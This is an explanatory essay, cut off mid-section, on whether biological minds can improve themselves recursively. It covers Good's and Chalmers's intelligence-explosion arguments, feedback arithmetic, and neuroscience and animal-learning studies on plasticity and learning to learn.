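# Can Biological Minds Improve Themselves Recursively? Evidence from Learning, Culture and the Prospect of Uploads

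## What it would mean for a mind to improve itself recursively

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability raise its capacity to make further gains. A child who learns to read, unlike one who learns a single fact, can then learn many other facts more easily. Her improvement would be recursive if those facts made her a better reader and reading better made her learn faster still. Theorists developed the idea for machines, but it could also apply to people and animals, who get better at things and sometimes at learning itself. Finding out whether their gains lead to further gains, how strongly and for how long, requires studying brains, schools and cultures. The answers also bear on uploads, hypothetical working copies of particular brains run on computers, because an upload would start out as a human mind.

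The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, both begin from this passage.

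Ashby (1956) had already suggested, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, that machines might surpass the brain as engines surpass muscle. But a stronger engine does not by itself make anyone better at designing engines. The difference in Good's 1965 argument is that the ability that grows also produces the growth.

The human case came up readily because Good's argument requires a mind that can work on minds, and people already do this to some extent by studying memory, inventing notations and training one another. Good thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. It is reasonable to ask whether the explosion began long ago at a slower pace. Some answered that a civilisation with farming, writing and science is already improving itself, but Yudkowsky thought this answer was badly confused. Much of the disagreement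 is about which part of a mind the feedback has to affect, so the parts need to be distinguished first.

### What there is to improve

A chess player can add to her knowledge by learning more openings, and improve her skill by getting quicker at spotting forks. She can also improve her method of learning, for example by finding out that going over her lost games teaches her more than playing new ones. But she cannot change her mental architecture at will, for example by doubling the number of positions she can hold in working memory, the small store that keeps items available while she thinks.

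Architecture here means the parts of a mind that are hard to change without disturbing the rest, such as the brain's wiring plan, the rules by which experience strengthens or weakens connections between nerve cells, and the capacity of working memory. Content means what a mind can easily add or change within its architecture, such as facts, skills and habits. Methods of learning can be either. Going over lost games is content, even though it affects learning, because it is a habit that a coach can teach in an afternoon. The rule by which a connection strengthens is architecture, because coaching does not change it.

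The line is between changes that are easier and harder to make, not between mental and physical ones, since every memory alters the brain somewhere. When critics pointed out in 2008 that brains rewire themselves throughout life, Yudkowsky replied that he meant the algorithms for changing connections were constant, not the connections themselves.

His own scheme, from a debate that year with the economist Robin Hanson, arranges the parts in levels. The object level is the concrete problem, such as building a bridge. The levels above it are knowledge (how gravity loads a beam), metaknowledge (how to run an experiment) and the cognitive level (the brain's own algorithms). The metacognitive level is whatever process shaped those algorithms, which for humans was natural selection. An engineer draws on all of these levels to build a bridge, but building it doesn't change how her neural circuitry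 works.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, reserved the term recursive self-improvement for a system that connects the top and bottom of this stack. Suppose someone gives a program the ordinary object-level task of writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the program stores its own memories by the old method, it can install the new one in itself, and its work on an outside problem becomes work on its own cognition. A psychologist who solved the same problem could publish the solution, but her own memory would stay the same.

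On this view, human history contains a great deal of growth but no closed loop. Yudkowsky points out that the gains from agriculture, science and computers compounded, but people could never use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. *Strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006), a mailing-list exchange, calls such a process "weakly self-improving", meaning that something constant, such as the modern human brain, acts on a growing pool of material, such as cultural knowledge.

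Yudkowsky's usage is stricter than it needs to be. If a better way of studying helps someone discover still better ways of studying, each gain makes further gains easier, and it would be odd not to call that recursive just because no learning rule in the brain has changed. Still, the strict usage marks an important difference, because a loop that runs through content stays within limits that only a change to the architecture could move. Chalmers suspects for a similar reason that enhancing a brain while keeping a biological core would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, since biological processing has speed limits and the brain's architecture may impose cognitive ones. We would need measurements, not just this distinction, to know how soon a content loop reaches such limits.

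### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument to expose its weakest step. In his version, a system can build a successor more intelligent than itself by some ratio, such as 10 per cent. Because the successor is more intelligent, it can build another that is better by at least the same ratio, and so on. At 10 per cent a step, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 steps. The argument depends on the gain not shrinking along the way. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

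The chain also cannot start unless its first member can make something better than itself, not just as good. People produce new human-level minds all the time by having children, but Chalmers observes that this method is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Good's argument therefore requires the ability to design minds, and general intelligence matters only insofar as it brings that ability.

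Chalmers thinks the thesis has some plausibility and offers Turing as a case. Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's on any scale that runs from mice to superintelligence, yet he designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that a small difference in ability can make a large difference in what a person produces. But the thesis requires the product to raise the next designer's ability by as much again, and Turing's computer did not produce a designer better than Turing. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the whole singularity hypothesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. Chalmers himself calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and names diminishing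 returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to it.

### The arithmetic of feedback

The dispute is easier to follow with a number attached. Let a first improvement have size g, and let each improvement bring about a further one, r times its own size, in the next round. Then r is the feedback strength, and when r is below 1 the gains add up to

g + rg + r²g + r³g + … = g/(1 − r).

With a first gain of 10 points and r = 0.5, later rounds add 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total approaches 20. At r = 1, every round adds another 10 points and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before. The table gives running totals, counting the first 10 points as round one.

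| Feedback strength r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | 11,639 | none |

In the long run, total improvement levels off if the strength is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. After five rounds, though, strengths of 0.9 and 1.1 give totals of 41 and 61, a difference that noisy test scores could easily hide. A human life may not contain many more rounds than that.

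The feedback in the upper rows is perfectly real, and it still runs out. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Each time the team pulled the control rod out a little, the radiation reading climbed and then levelled off, because each fission was causing, on average, slightly less than one more. When the average reached 1.0006 the reading doubled every two minutes and went on doubling until Fermi shut the pile down. There had been chain reactions all morning. They had merely been losing more neutrons than they made. (Yudkowsky is careful to say that uranium is not intelligent and that he intends no argument by analogy.)

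The pile also shows that a loop's strength is separate from its speed. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. Yudkowsky notes that if the undelayed neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the reading would have doubled every tenth of a second. For a mind, a round of improvement might take an afternoon or a generation, and r does not measure how long it takes.

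A loop with r below 1 is still useful because it multiplies improvements that come from outside. If a teacher keeps supplying lessons worth 10 points each and r is 0.5, each lesson ends up worth 20 points. The pupil keeps improving for as long as the lessons continue and stops soon after they end. Long, steady improvement is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining process unless somebody has checked what happens when the outside help ends.

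r also doesn't have to stay the same. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If this continues indefinitely, intelligence approaches a level about 21 per cent above its starting point. Returns diminish far more steeply in the scenario Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", where an amount of work w on one's own performance yields only the logarithm of w. Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908, and adding that yield to the original work raises the result to 6.915.

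Improvement does not always come in rounds, and theorists often prefer a continuous form, which ties the speed of improvement to the present level of ability I:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here k is a positive constant, and the exponent p measures how much being better helps a system to get better. At p = 0 it does not help at all, and ability rises in a straight line. *Hard Takeoff* has the financial equivalent, a bond whose owner spends the interest every year. At p = 1 the owner reinvests the interest, and growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Between 0 and 1, ability helps less than proportionately: it still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is greater than 1 each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date,

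t = 1/[(p − 1)kI₀^(p−1)],

where I₀ is the starting level. With I₀ = 1, k = 0.1 per year and p = 2, that date is ten years off. No real quantity gets there, because some limit that the equation leaves out takes over first. Yudkowsky mentions a formula of this explosive kind only to say that he is not predicting it literally.

The sum and the equation describe slightly different feedback. In the sum, each gain depends on the size of the previous gain, so the process can die away. In the equation, the rate of growth depends on all the ability accumulated so far, and growth never quite stops while k stays positive. Making it level off requires a ceiling C, added for instance by multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − I/C). With p = 1, this gives an S-shaped curve that is almost indistinguishable from an exponential early on. Once ability passes half of C, the shrinking distance to the ceiling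 slows growth more than rising ability speeds it up, so improvement slows even though ability still feeds back into growth as it did at the start.

Yudkowsky doubted that a mind rewriting itself would improve so gradually. He expected it either to peter out or to take off, because anything in between would require returns to diminish in exactly the right way. This is fair if r is fixed, because the range between 0.9994 and 1.0006 is very narrow. But if the easy improvements come first, r can start above 1 and fall below it, and growth will be fast, then slow, then stop, without any fine tuning. Yudkowsky took the history of brain evolution and technology as evidence against returns diminishing in this way. But by his own account, the architecture of the brains behind that history was not part of the loop, so the history is uncertain evidence about a loop that includes architecture.

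Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For example, exponential growth in I is linear growth in the logarithm of I. A value of r or p computed from test points therefore depends partly on how the test-makers spaced the points. Hours of study are a safer measure because they do not depend on how anyone defines a point. They can show, for instance, that a person's second language took less study than her first, and her third less than her second.

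### Three tests for the evidence

Studies of animals and people seldom report anything like r. They usually report that some training, drug, school or custom made the subjects better at something, but that alone does not make a loop. Three tests sort the cases: whether the gain increases the capacity to improve, whether it carries over to new tasks, and whether the loop repeats.

Many impressive gains do not increase the capacity to improve further. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs faster, can be run on its own code to produce a faster compiler. Running that compiler on its own code again produces no further gain, because it makes the same optimisations, only more quickly. A remark in the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) gives the general rule that a process applied to itself can stall for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded. Similarly, a typist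 who doubles her speed does not become better at learning unless slow typing was holding her learning back.

Gains need to carry over to new tasks because the next improvement is nearly always a different problem from the last one, since nobody can make the same discovery twice. A gain confined to the task that produced it would not help with the next improvement. Chalmers also distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself from the capacities people care about, and warns that the two may not rise together. For example, skill at programming might help produce more skill at programming without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems.

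On repetition, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* usefully distinguishes cascades from cycles. In a cascade, one thing leads to another of a different kind, as farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, the output goes back in by the same route every time. Cascades can run a long way, but nothing guarantees the next step. Yudkowsky argues that human insights cascade without quite cycling. On his account, Newton's calculus made a vast range of problems easier, but no one can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful. A loop can also fail to repeat because no one wants to continue it. Chalmers thinks missing or contrary motivation is the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion, and motivation can also fail in people, as when someone learns a good study technique and then drops it.

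The test of repetition is the hardest to carry out. A study must measure gains over two rounds to calculate r, the ratio between them, and over a third to find out whether r is holding steady or falling.

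## What a brain can and cannot change in its own structure

The most direct way for a biological mind to improve itself recursively would be to change its own brain. If learning altered a brain's architecture in ways that made it better at learning, each round of the loop would start with a better learner. Brains do change their structure throughout life, in several ways and at several speeds, but neuroscientists disagree about how much of this change reaches the architecture.

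### From synapses to metaplasticity

The best-studied changes happen at synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. When a cell repeatedly helps to fire its neighbour, the synapse between them strengthens, and the same input later has a larger effect. Other patterns of activity weaken it. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian plasticity, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Without a limit, the strengthening would escalate, because a stronger synapse makes the neighbour fire more readily, which strengthens the synapse further. Homeostatic plasticity, an adjustment of a cell's overall responsiveness, prevents this. So the brain does contain a feedback loop that could grow explosively, but the loop amplifies connections rather than ability, since a brain with every connection at full strength would have learned nothing.

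Nerve cells also grow new branches and synapses and lose old ones. A child's brain makes many more synapses than it keeps. In adults, growth tends to be local. When Michael Merzenich and his colleagues amputated a single finger in monkeys, the patches of cortex (the brain's outer layer) that served the neighbouring fingers spread slightly into the area that had served the missing one. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* recounts that researchers attributed this to denser branching of existing cells and proposed that such changes could extend about 2 millimetres.

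A slower change involves myelin, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres, which the brain keeps adding well into adulthood. Myelin makes signals travel much faster, so adding more changes when a signal arrives but not which cells receive it.

None of these changes has to make the next one easier. Metaplasticity does, because it changes how readily synapses change. In the growth equation dI/dt = kI^p, it would appear as a change in k. A larger k speeds up every later improvement, so metaplasticity is the closest thing in brain tissue to an improvement in the ability to improve. But a single rise in k only means that a given level is reached sooner. Recursive improvement through the brain's own structure would require the faster learning to raise k again.

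### Critical periods and their brakes

Development changes k on a large scale. A critical period is a time, usually early in life, when experience has lasting effects on the brain that it would not have later. Absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing a reference note, is a standard example. About one person in ten thousand has it. Most began music lessons before age six, and lessons that begin after nine very rarely produce it.

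Gervain, Vines and colleagues (2013), in *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, attribute the end of a critical period to molecular "brakes". One brake is histone deacetylase (HDAC), an enzyme that makes cells pack their DNA more tightly and so keeps some genes quiet. Another works through signals from myelin. If they are right, the adult brain may have kept its early plasticity in a suppressed form, and releasing a brake might restore it. Drugs that block HDAC had already allowed adult mice to recover from amblyopia (lazy eye), which normally becomes permanent after early life.

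Gervain and colleagues tested this in people using valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that also blocks HDAC. They gave 24 healthy young men, most with little or no musical training, either valproate or a placebo for 15 days. In the second week, the men watched a daily ten-minute video that paired six notes with six first names. They then heard 18 piano tones and tried to name each one. Guessing would give an average of 3 correct answers. The valproate group averaged 5.09 and the placebo group 3.50. A gap at least this large would arise about one time in fifty if the drug did nothing. After a break of two to four weeks, 18 of the men swapped treatments and learned six new notes. This time neither group clearly beat chance, and the men on valproate scored slightly lower (2.75 against 3.33).

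The researchers suspect that the first set of names interfered with the second. That is possible, but the finding then rests on 11 men who took the drug and 12 who did not. The blinding was also weak, since 17 of the 18 men who completed the trial correctly guessed when they had taken valproate, mostly because it made them drowsy or sick. The score of 5 out of 18, or 28 per cent, is well inside the range of 10 to 40 per cent that Gervain and colleagues give for people without absolute pitch. People who have it score between 70 and 99 per cent. The researchers called the trial a proof of concept that needed replication.

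*Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* (2019) notes the same shortfall, but it also challenges the idea that the learning window closes before adulthood, since some adults learned through intensive practice alone. *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood* (Wong, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) also describes adults who learned to judge pitch quickly and accurately. If practice can do this, the window narrows but does not close, and a drug that worked would mainly save time.

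The evidence from mice is stronger. Adolescent mice readily learn to prefer bedding they associate with company, but adults normally do not. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (2023), Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues gave adult mice a single injection of either a psychedelic drug or salt water and tested them 48 hours later. Mice given psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine (9 to 18 per group) learned the preference, and mice given salt water did not. The ability to learn it disappeared within a week of the ketamine dose, but lasted two weeks after psilocybin, three after LSD and at least four after ibogaine. The order is the same for how long the drugs' subjective effects last in people, from two hours or less for ketamine to as much as three days for ibogaine.

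To find out what had changed, the team cut slices from the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, and bathed them in oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. The oxytocin made incoming signals less frequent in slices from mice that had received a psychedelic, but not in slices from mice that had received salt water or cocaine. Before the team added oxytocin, the psychedelics had made no measurable difference to these signals. The drugs had left the synapses much as they were but made them easier to change, an effect called metaplasticity.

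However, the same drugs did not affect how strongly the mice learned to seek cocaine, so they had not made the animals better learners in general. Setting also mattered in the group's earlier mouse study, where MDMA reopened the window only when the animals had company, according to the review *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*. Both studies come from the same laboratory, so the second is not an independent replication.

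MDMA also had no additional effect on juvenile mice, whose critical period was already open. The drugs seem to restore a youthful level of plasticity without exceeding it, and every human adult had that plasticity when young and still ended up with an ordinary adult mind. Combining an adult's knowledge with a child's plasticity would be new, however. The combination might be powerful, or the new learning might overwrite the old.

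### What monkeys could not learn in a day

Adult brains still learn despite the brakes on plasticity. To find out what they cannot easily learn, researchers have used brain–computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into the movement of a cursor. This method lets experimenters decide exactly which activity counts as success.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded 85 to 91 neural signals from the motor cortex of two rhesus macaques. The monkeys steered a cursor to eight targets by changing this activity, while their hands stayed almost still. The signals did not vary independently. Cells that share an input tend to rise and fall together, for example. In principle 90 signals can combine in a space of 90 dimensions, but most of the shared variation stayed within about ten. Sadtler and colleagues call this smaller space the intrinsic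 manifold. If we leave out a step that smooths the movement over time, their interface worked in two stages:

z = Bu, then v = Az.

Here u lists the activity of all the recorded signals, z gives the strengths of the ten shared patterns, and v is the cursor's velocity. Each day the team waited until the monkey was steering well, then altered either A or B.

Altering A keeps the same patterns but changes their effects, so a pattern that moved the cursor left might now move it up. Altering B makes the cursor depend on patterns that the monkey's network does not normally produce. For example, if the firing rates of two cells always rise together because the cells share an input, the new mapping might require one to rise while the other falls.

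Both alterations spoiled the monkeys' aim at first. Over the following hours, the monkeys largely recovered when the team had altered A (42 sessions) but hardly recovered when it had altered B (54 sessions). The team then restored the original mapping. After a new A, the monkeys were briefly clumsy, which suggests they had to undo something they had learned. After a new B, they steered normally straight away, as if they had learned little or nothing. The team had matched the two alterations for the initial loss of control and for how far individual cells would need to shift, so the difference in recovery did not arise simply because the alterations to B were bigger.

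Matthew Golub and colleagues found that the monkeys adapted to a new A by keeping the same stock of activity patterns and using old ones for new purposes, which was less demanding than reshaping their activity to suit it. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) calls this reassociation. Quick learning may still change some connections. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice got better at controlling an interface with a single cell in about seven minutes, and the title refers to a change in connectivity during learning.

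Sadtler and colleagues briefly mention that their monkeys did not get better at learning over the course of the study. The animals practised adapting to new mappings in dozens of sessions, so this is close to a direct test of whether practice at learning improves learning. The feedback strength in this case was about zero, though two monkeys and one small region of cortex are too small a sample to draw conclusions about minds in general.

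Sadtler and colleagues had guessed that several days of practice might help monkeys overcome this limit, and in 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues tested the idea in two monkeys. They ran 15 experiments, each lasting 6 to 16 days. The monkeys learned mappings outside the manifold about as well as they had learned the easier mappings in one day, and new patterns of neural activity drove the cursor. But the researchers had to introduce each new mapping in small steps. When they presented it all at once, learning was inconsistent even over many days. The monkeys extended their repertoire with help from people who could see their neural activity and use it to plan the training.

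In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2024), Oby and colleagues challenged monkeys to reverse or depart from the characteristic sequences of activity in their motor cortex. The monkeys found this nearly impossible even after extended practice, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025). Carnegie Mellon University adds that neither rewards nor visual feedback on how to break the sequence helped. Orsborn, in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025), concludes only that such sequences cannot change rapidly. This is the safer reading, because monkeys overcame the 2014 limit after about a week of staged practice.

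The constraint may have benefits. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reports that learning in simulated networks was stable when the manifold constrained changes in the connections. A brain that could produce any pattern of activity might lose its existing skills more easily. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that recombining old ideas may use patterns within a manifold, while creating new kinds of idea may require patterns outside it. Evidence from cursor control in monkeys gives this guess very little support.

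### Does the cortex reorganise?

Injury is a harsher test than a cursor task, because it leaves a piece of cortex without its usual input. In the best-known case, Tim Pons and colleagues examined monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm years before. The area that had served the arm now responded to the face, across 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex. According to *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, Merzenich agreed that this overturned the 2-millimetre rule. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014) describes such findings as part of a wider shift away from the belief that the adult nervous system is hardwired.

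*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that researchers have mistaken changes in their maps of the cortex for changes in the cortex itself. Researchers often label each spot of cortex by whatever makes it respond most strongly. A spot that responds with a strength of 10 to the hand and 3 to the face is therefore labelled "hand". If the person loses the hand, the label changes to "face", even though the spot's response to the face is still 3.

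Makin and Krakauer therefore count a new map as reorganisation only if the area receives a new input and performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal animal, and both matter for behaviour. They argue that no known case meets these criteria. For example, after a stroke in mice destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker, no new cells began responding to that whisker, although neighbouring cells seemed to have taken over the patch's work. Some of these neighbours had responded to the whisker all along, and their responses grew stronger only when researchers plucked the other whiskers, which forced the animal to rely on that one.

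Their hardest case is an experiment in which surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed patches of cells tuned to the orientation of lines, as the visual cortex does. With their normal visual pathway destroyed, the ferrets could still tell a light from a sound, and they lost much of this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a light is a generic operation that auditory cortex could perform on any input. They are right about the task, but it did not require the ferrets to distinguish orientations, so their success does not show whether the new orientation map was useful to them.

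On amputation, the strongest evidence is a 2025 study by Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues. They scanned three adults before surgeons removed an arm and followed them afterwards, in one case for five years. When the patients tried to move their missing fingers, their brain activity closely resembled that from before the operation, and the brain's lip area had not spread into its hand area. Three patients is a small sample, but comparing each with their own earlier scans is more reliable than comparing amputees with other people, as most earlier studies had done. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, had already found that pain in a missing limb did not depend on such remapping.

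Others see more flexibility, and some hold that areas of human cortex are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on many unrelated functions. There is also evidence from adults. In *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics*, surgeons rerouted an elbow muscle to give paralysed patients a grip, and over months of relearning the muscle's representation moved towards the hand area of the cortex. The researchers call this only an indication because they had so few patients. *Beyond motor recovery*, a clinical review from 2026, reports that changes in the motor cortex after facial nerve damage are larger in patients with worse symptoms. Makin and Krakauer could explain both results as the strengthening of existing connections, and neither clearly shows an area performing a new computation.

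The dispute matters less for self-improvement than its intensity suggests. If Makin and Krakauer are right, an inherited blueprint limits what each area can do at every age. If their opponents are right, an area can take on new work, but in most of these cases it does so after losing its old input, and the brain gains no extra cortex.

### Access to the machinery

Yudkowsky argues that human progress has never reached the brain's own algorithms, in part because people lack access to them. To improve its own machinery deliberately, a mind would have to see that machinery, understand it, change it and check whether the change had helped.

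People cannot observe their own synapses by introspection. The interface experiments partly overcame this limit by showing monkeys their own neural activity as a moving cursor, and the monkeys learned some mappings within a few hours. But the same kind of feedback did not enable them to reverse a sequence of neural activity. A person who had studied neuroscience might make more of the display, but understanding what the cells should do would not by itself enable her to make them do it.

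Brains are hard to understand because they are difficult to examine while alive and because evolution did not divide them into labelled parts. Rabbit brains are hard to understand in many of the same ways, so the difficulty does not come from a paradox about minds knowing themselves. A mind with a separate, documented store for facts could double the store in a copy of itself, compare the copy with the original and keep whichever did better. A person has no such part to enlarge and no spare copy to test. A machine whose abilities came from training, with no one designing its parts, might not find its own workings much easier to understand. The obstacles for people are practical, and neuroscience may reduce them.

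The tools for altering a brain are also crude. Gervain and colleagues concede that a drug that spreads through the whole body is imprecise, and it may affect different types of cells differently. More direct methods, such as gene editing and implants, have their own problems. Checking the results is slow in any case. The valproate trial took 15 days of treatment per person and still left it unclear whether the drug had worked. Yudkowsky's argument therefore describes the present well, but it does not show that access is impossible.

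A brain can change without having access to its own structure. A violinist practises to play better, and her synapses change whether or not she knows they exist. Learning to read also alters the brain without the reader intending it. By contrast, someone who takes a drug because she knows it lifts a limit on plasticity is choosing a change in her brain for its expected effect.

Gervain and colleagues describe critical periods as closing through a combination of maturation and experience. To the extent that experience contributes, early learning helps to lower k, and the feedback through the tissue is negative. If learning instead happened to leave the brain more plastic, experience could close the loop without anyone understanding it. As it is, a mind would have to reverse the effect deliberately.

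Among these experiments, the valproate trial came closest to a deliberate change of this kind in people. Researchers chose the drug because they understood something about how a brake on plasticity works. But the men who took it did not know the hypothesis, and getting slightly better at matching piano notes to first names would not have helped anyone find a better drug.

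## Learning to learn in animals and people

A brain can get faster at learning without changing its learning rules if what it already knows makes the next problem easier. Psychologists call this learning to learn. In the classic demonstration, from 1949, the American psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys hundreds of small puzzles, one after another.

### Harlow's monkeys

Each monkey faced a tray with two wells, each covered by a different object. One object always had food under it and the other never did. The monkey lifted one object and ate the food if there was any. The experimenter then set the objects' positions at random for the next trial. After a few trials, usually six, the experimenter replaced both objects with new ones and the monkey had to start again.

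Harlow's monkeys could not know in advance which object was right, so their first choice in every problem was a guess. Experience could not raise its accuracy above 50 per cent, but it could improve the second choice. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys' second choice was right 52 per cent of the time in the first eight problems and more than 90 per cent of the time in the last 112 of the 344 problems.

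Suppose that in an early problem there is food under a red funnel and none under a blue box. On trial 1 the funnel is on the left, and the monkey lifts it and eats. It cannot yet tell whether food goes with the funnel or with the left side. On trial 2 the funnel is on the right, but the monkey reaches left again and finds nothing under the box. On trial 3 it tries the funnel and eats, but on trial 4 it goes back to check the box. Harlow found that early errors followed patterns like these. The monkeys confused an object with its position, favoured one side, explored the object they had not chosen, or stuck with an object they liked.

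Suppose a late problem pairs a green cup with a white ring, neither of which the monkey has seen before. It lifts the cup and finds nothing. On trial 2 and every trial after that, it lifts the ring, whichever side the ring is on. The monkey has learned from earlier problems that the food stays with the same object regardless of side, so it needs only one trial to know whether to stay with the object it lifted or switch to the other.

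Medin reports that early in training, monkeys did better after a lucky first guess than after a wrong one, but later they did better after a wrong one. This reversal makes it hard to explain their learning as simple habit, because if reward merely strengthened whatever the animal had just done, the lucky guess should have kept its advantage.

Harlow concluded that the monkeys had acquired a general ability to learn such problems, and doubted that they remembered the individual ones. But young monkeys in a later study scored above chance on 90 old problems after a month, so he had underestimated their memories. Medin doubted that the general ability had to be very abstract. He thought the monkeys' expectations of reward might simply carry over from one pair of objects to the next. The two accounts differ on how broadly the skill should transfer, but in both, past learning speeds up new learning.

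However, scores on the puzzle have a low ceiling. Even a monkey with a perfect method has to guess on trial 1, so it averages 5.5 correct choices out of six. Once an animal nears that score, the test cannot measure further improvement in its learning. A learning set therefore shows one clear round of feedback but gives almost no information about a second.

### Species, ages and test details

Chimpanzees seem to need less varied practice than monkeys, but much of this apparent gap may come from what the animals had practised. In one study Medin reviews, chimpanzees worked with a single pair of objects while the experimenter kept reversing which one had the food. When they moved on to new pairs, they immediately chose well on the second trial. Monkeys that had spent 2,000 trials on six pairs learned new pairs no faster than monkeys without that training, but the chimpanzees' practice with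 reversals was a different kind of training. Five other monkeys worked through every combination of only four objects, so that an object that was the right choice in one problem was the wrong choice in another, and they immediately did very well on new pairs.

Rats did poorly in early comparisons, which used visual cues, but they rely heavily on smell. When Slotnick and Katz tested them with odours in the 1970s, the rats formed learning sets quickly. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning* (Maor, Atwell and colleagues, 2026), five rats had to respond only when an odour differed from the one before it. They needed nine or ten sessions to master this rule with eight odours, but then reached 80 per cent accuracy within a single session with eight new ones.

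Experience can lower an animal's capacity to learn as well as raise it. In an unpublished experiment that Medin describes, monkeys first saw a single object over a middle well and learned almost nothing from finding food there. The experimenters had previously used that well only to get the animals used to lifting objects, and Medin suspects that this had taught the monkeys to ignore whatever was on it. In another study, squirrel monkeys spent 3,000 trials with objects that were rewarded at random half the time, and they were slower to form a learning set afterwards.

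Learning to learn also depends on age. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, compared monkeys between 60 and 360 days old. The ability to learn a first pair of objects stopped improving at about 150 days. Learning sets were practically absent in the youngest animals and still below the adult level in the oldest. Monkeys apparently become good at learning single problems well before they can learn a general method from many of them, which suggests that learning to learn needs brain structures that mature later.

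The most useful animal data on feedback strength come from a study that used several new problems in a row. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, taught three macaques which of two buttons to press for each of two new pictures. Once the monkeys had mastered one pair, they started another. Across 14 sessions, the later pairs took a smaller share of the day's trials than the first. When the researchers switched the correct buttons for the first pair, two of the monkeys took longer to learn the new answers than they had taken to learn the original ones.

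Only one monkey learned three new pairs in a day. Over five sessions, it learned the second pair faster than the first, but the third more slowly than the second. The gain did not continue into a second round of feedback, though tiredness or a full stomach could explain the slowdown, and one animal is weak evidence.

### How slow learning could build a fast learner

The monkeys need hundreds of problems to acquire the method, but then only a single trial to apply it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the slow and fast learning are separate processes, and that the slow one builds the fast one.

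The slow process is the standard account of learning from reward. Nerve cells that release the chemical dopamine signal a prediction error,

δ = reward received − reward expected,

The full version of the error also counts changes in expected future reward. A positive error strengthens the connections that led to the action, and a negative one weakens them. Each error changes the connections only a little.

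The fast process happens in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, together with deeper regions connected to it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson treat these as a recurrent network, meaning one whose activity feeds back into itself. Its activity h at time t depends on its previous activity, on what the animal now observes (o), and on its last action (a) and reward (r, which here is not the feedback strength):

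hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; w).

Dopamine adjusts the connection strengths, w, over many problems, until the activity, h, lets the outcome of one trial guide the next choice. When the experienced monkey lifts the cup and finds nothing, the pattern "cup, no food" persists in its prefrontal activity and steers its next choice to the ring, without any synapse having to change between the two trials.

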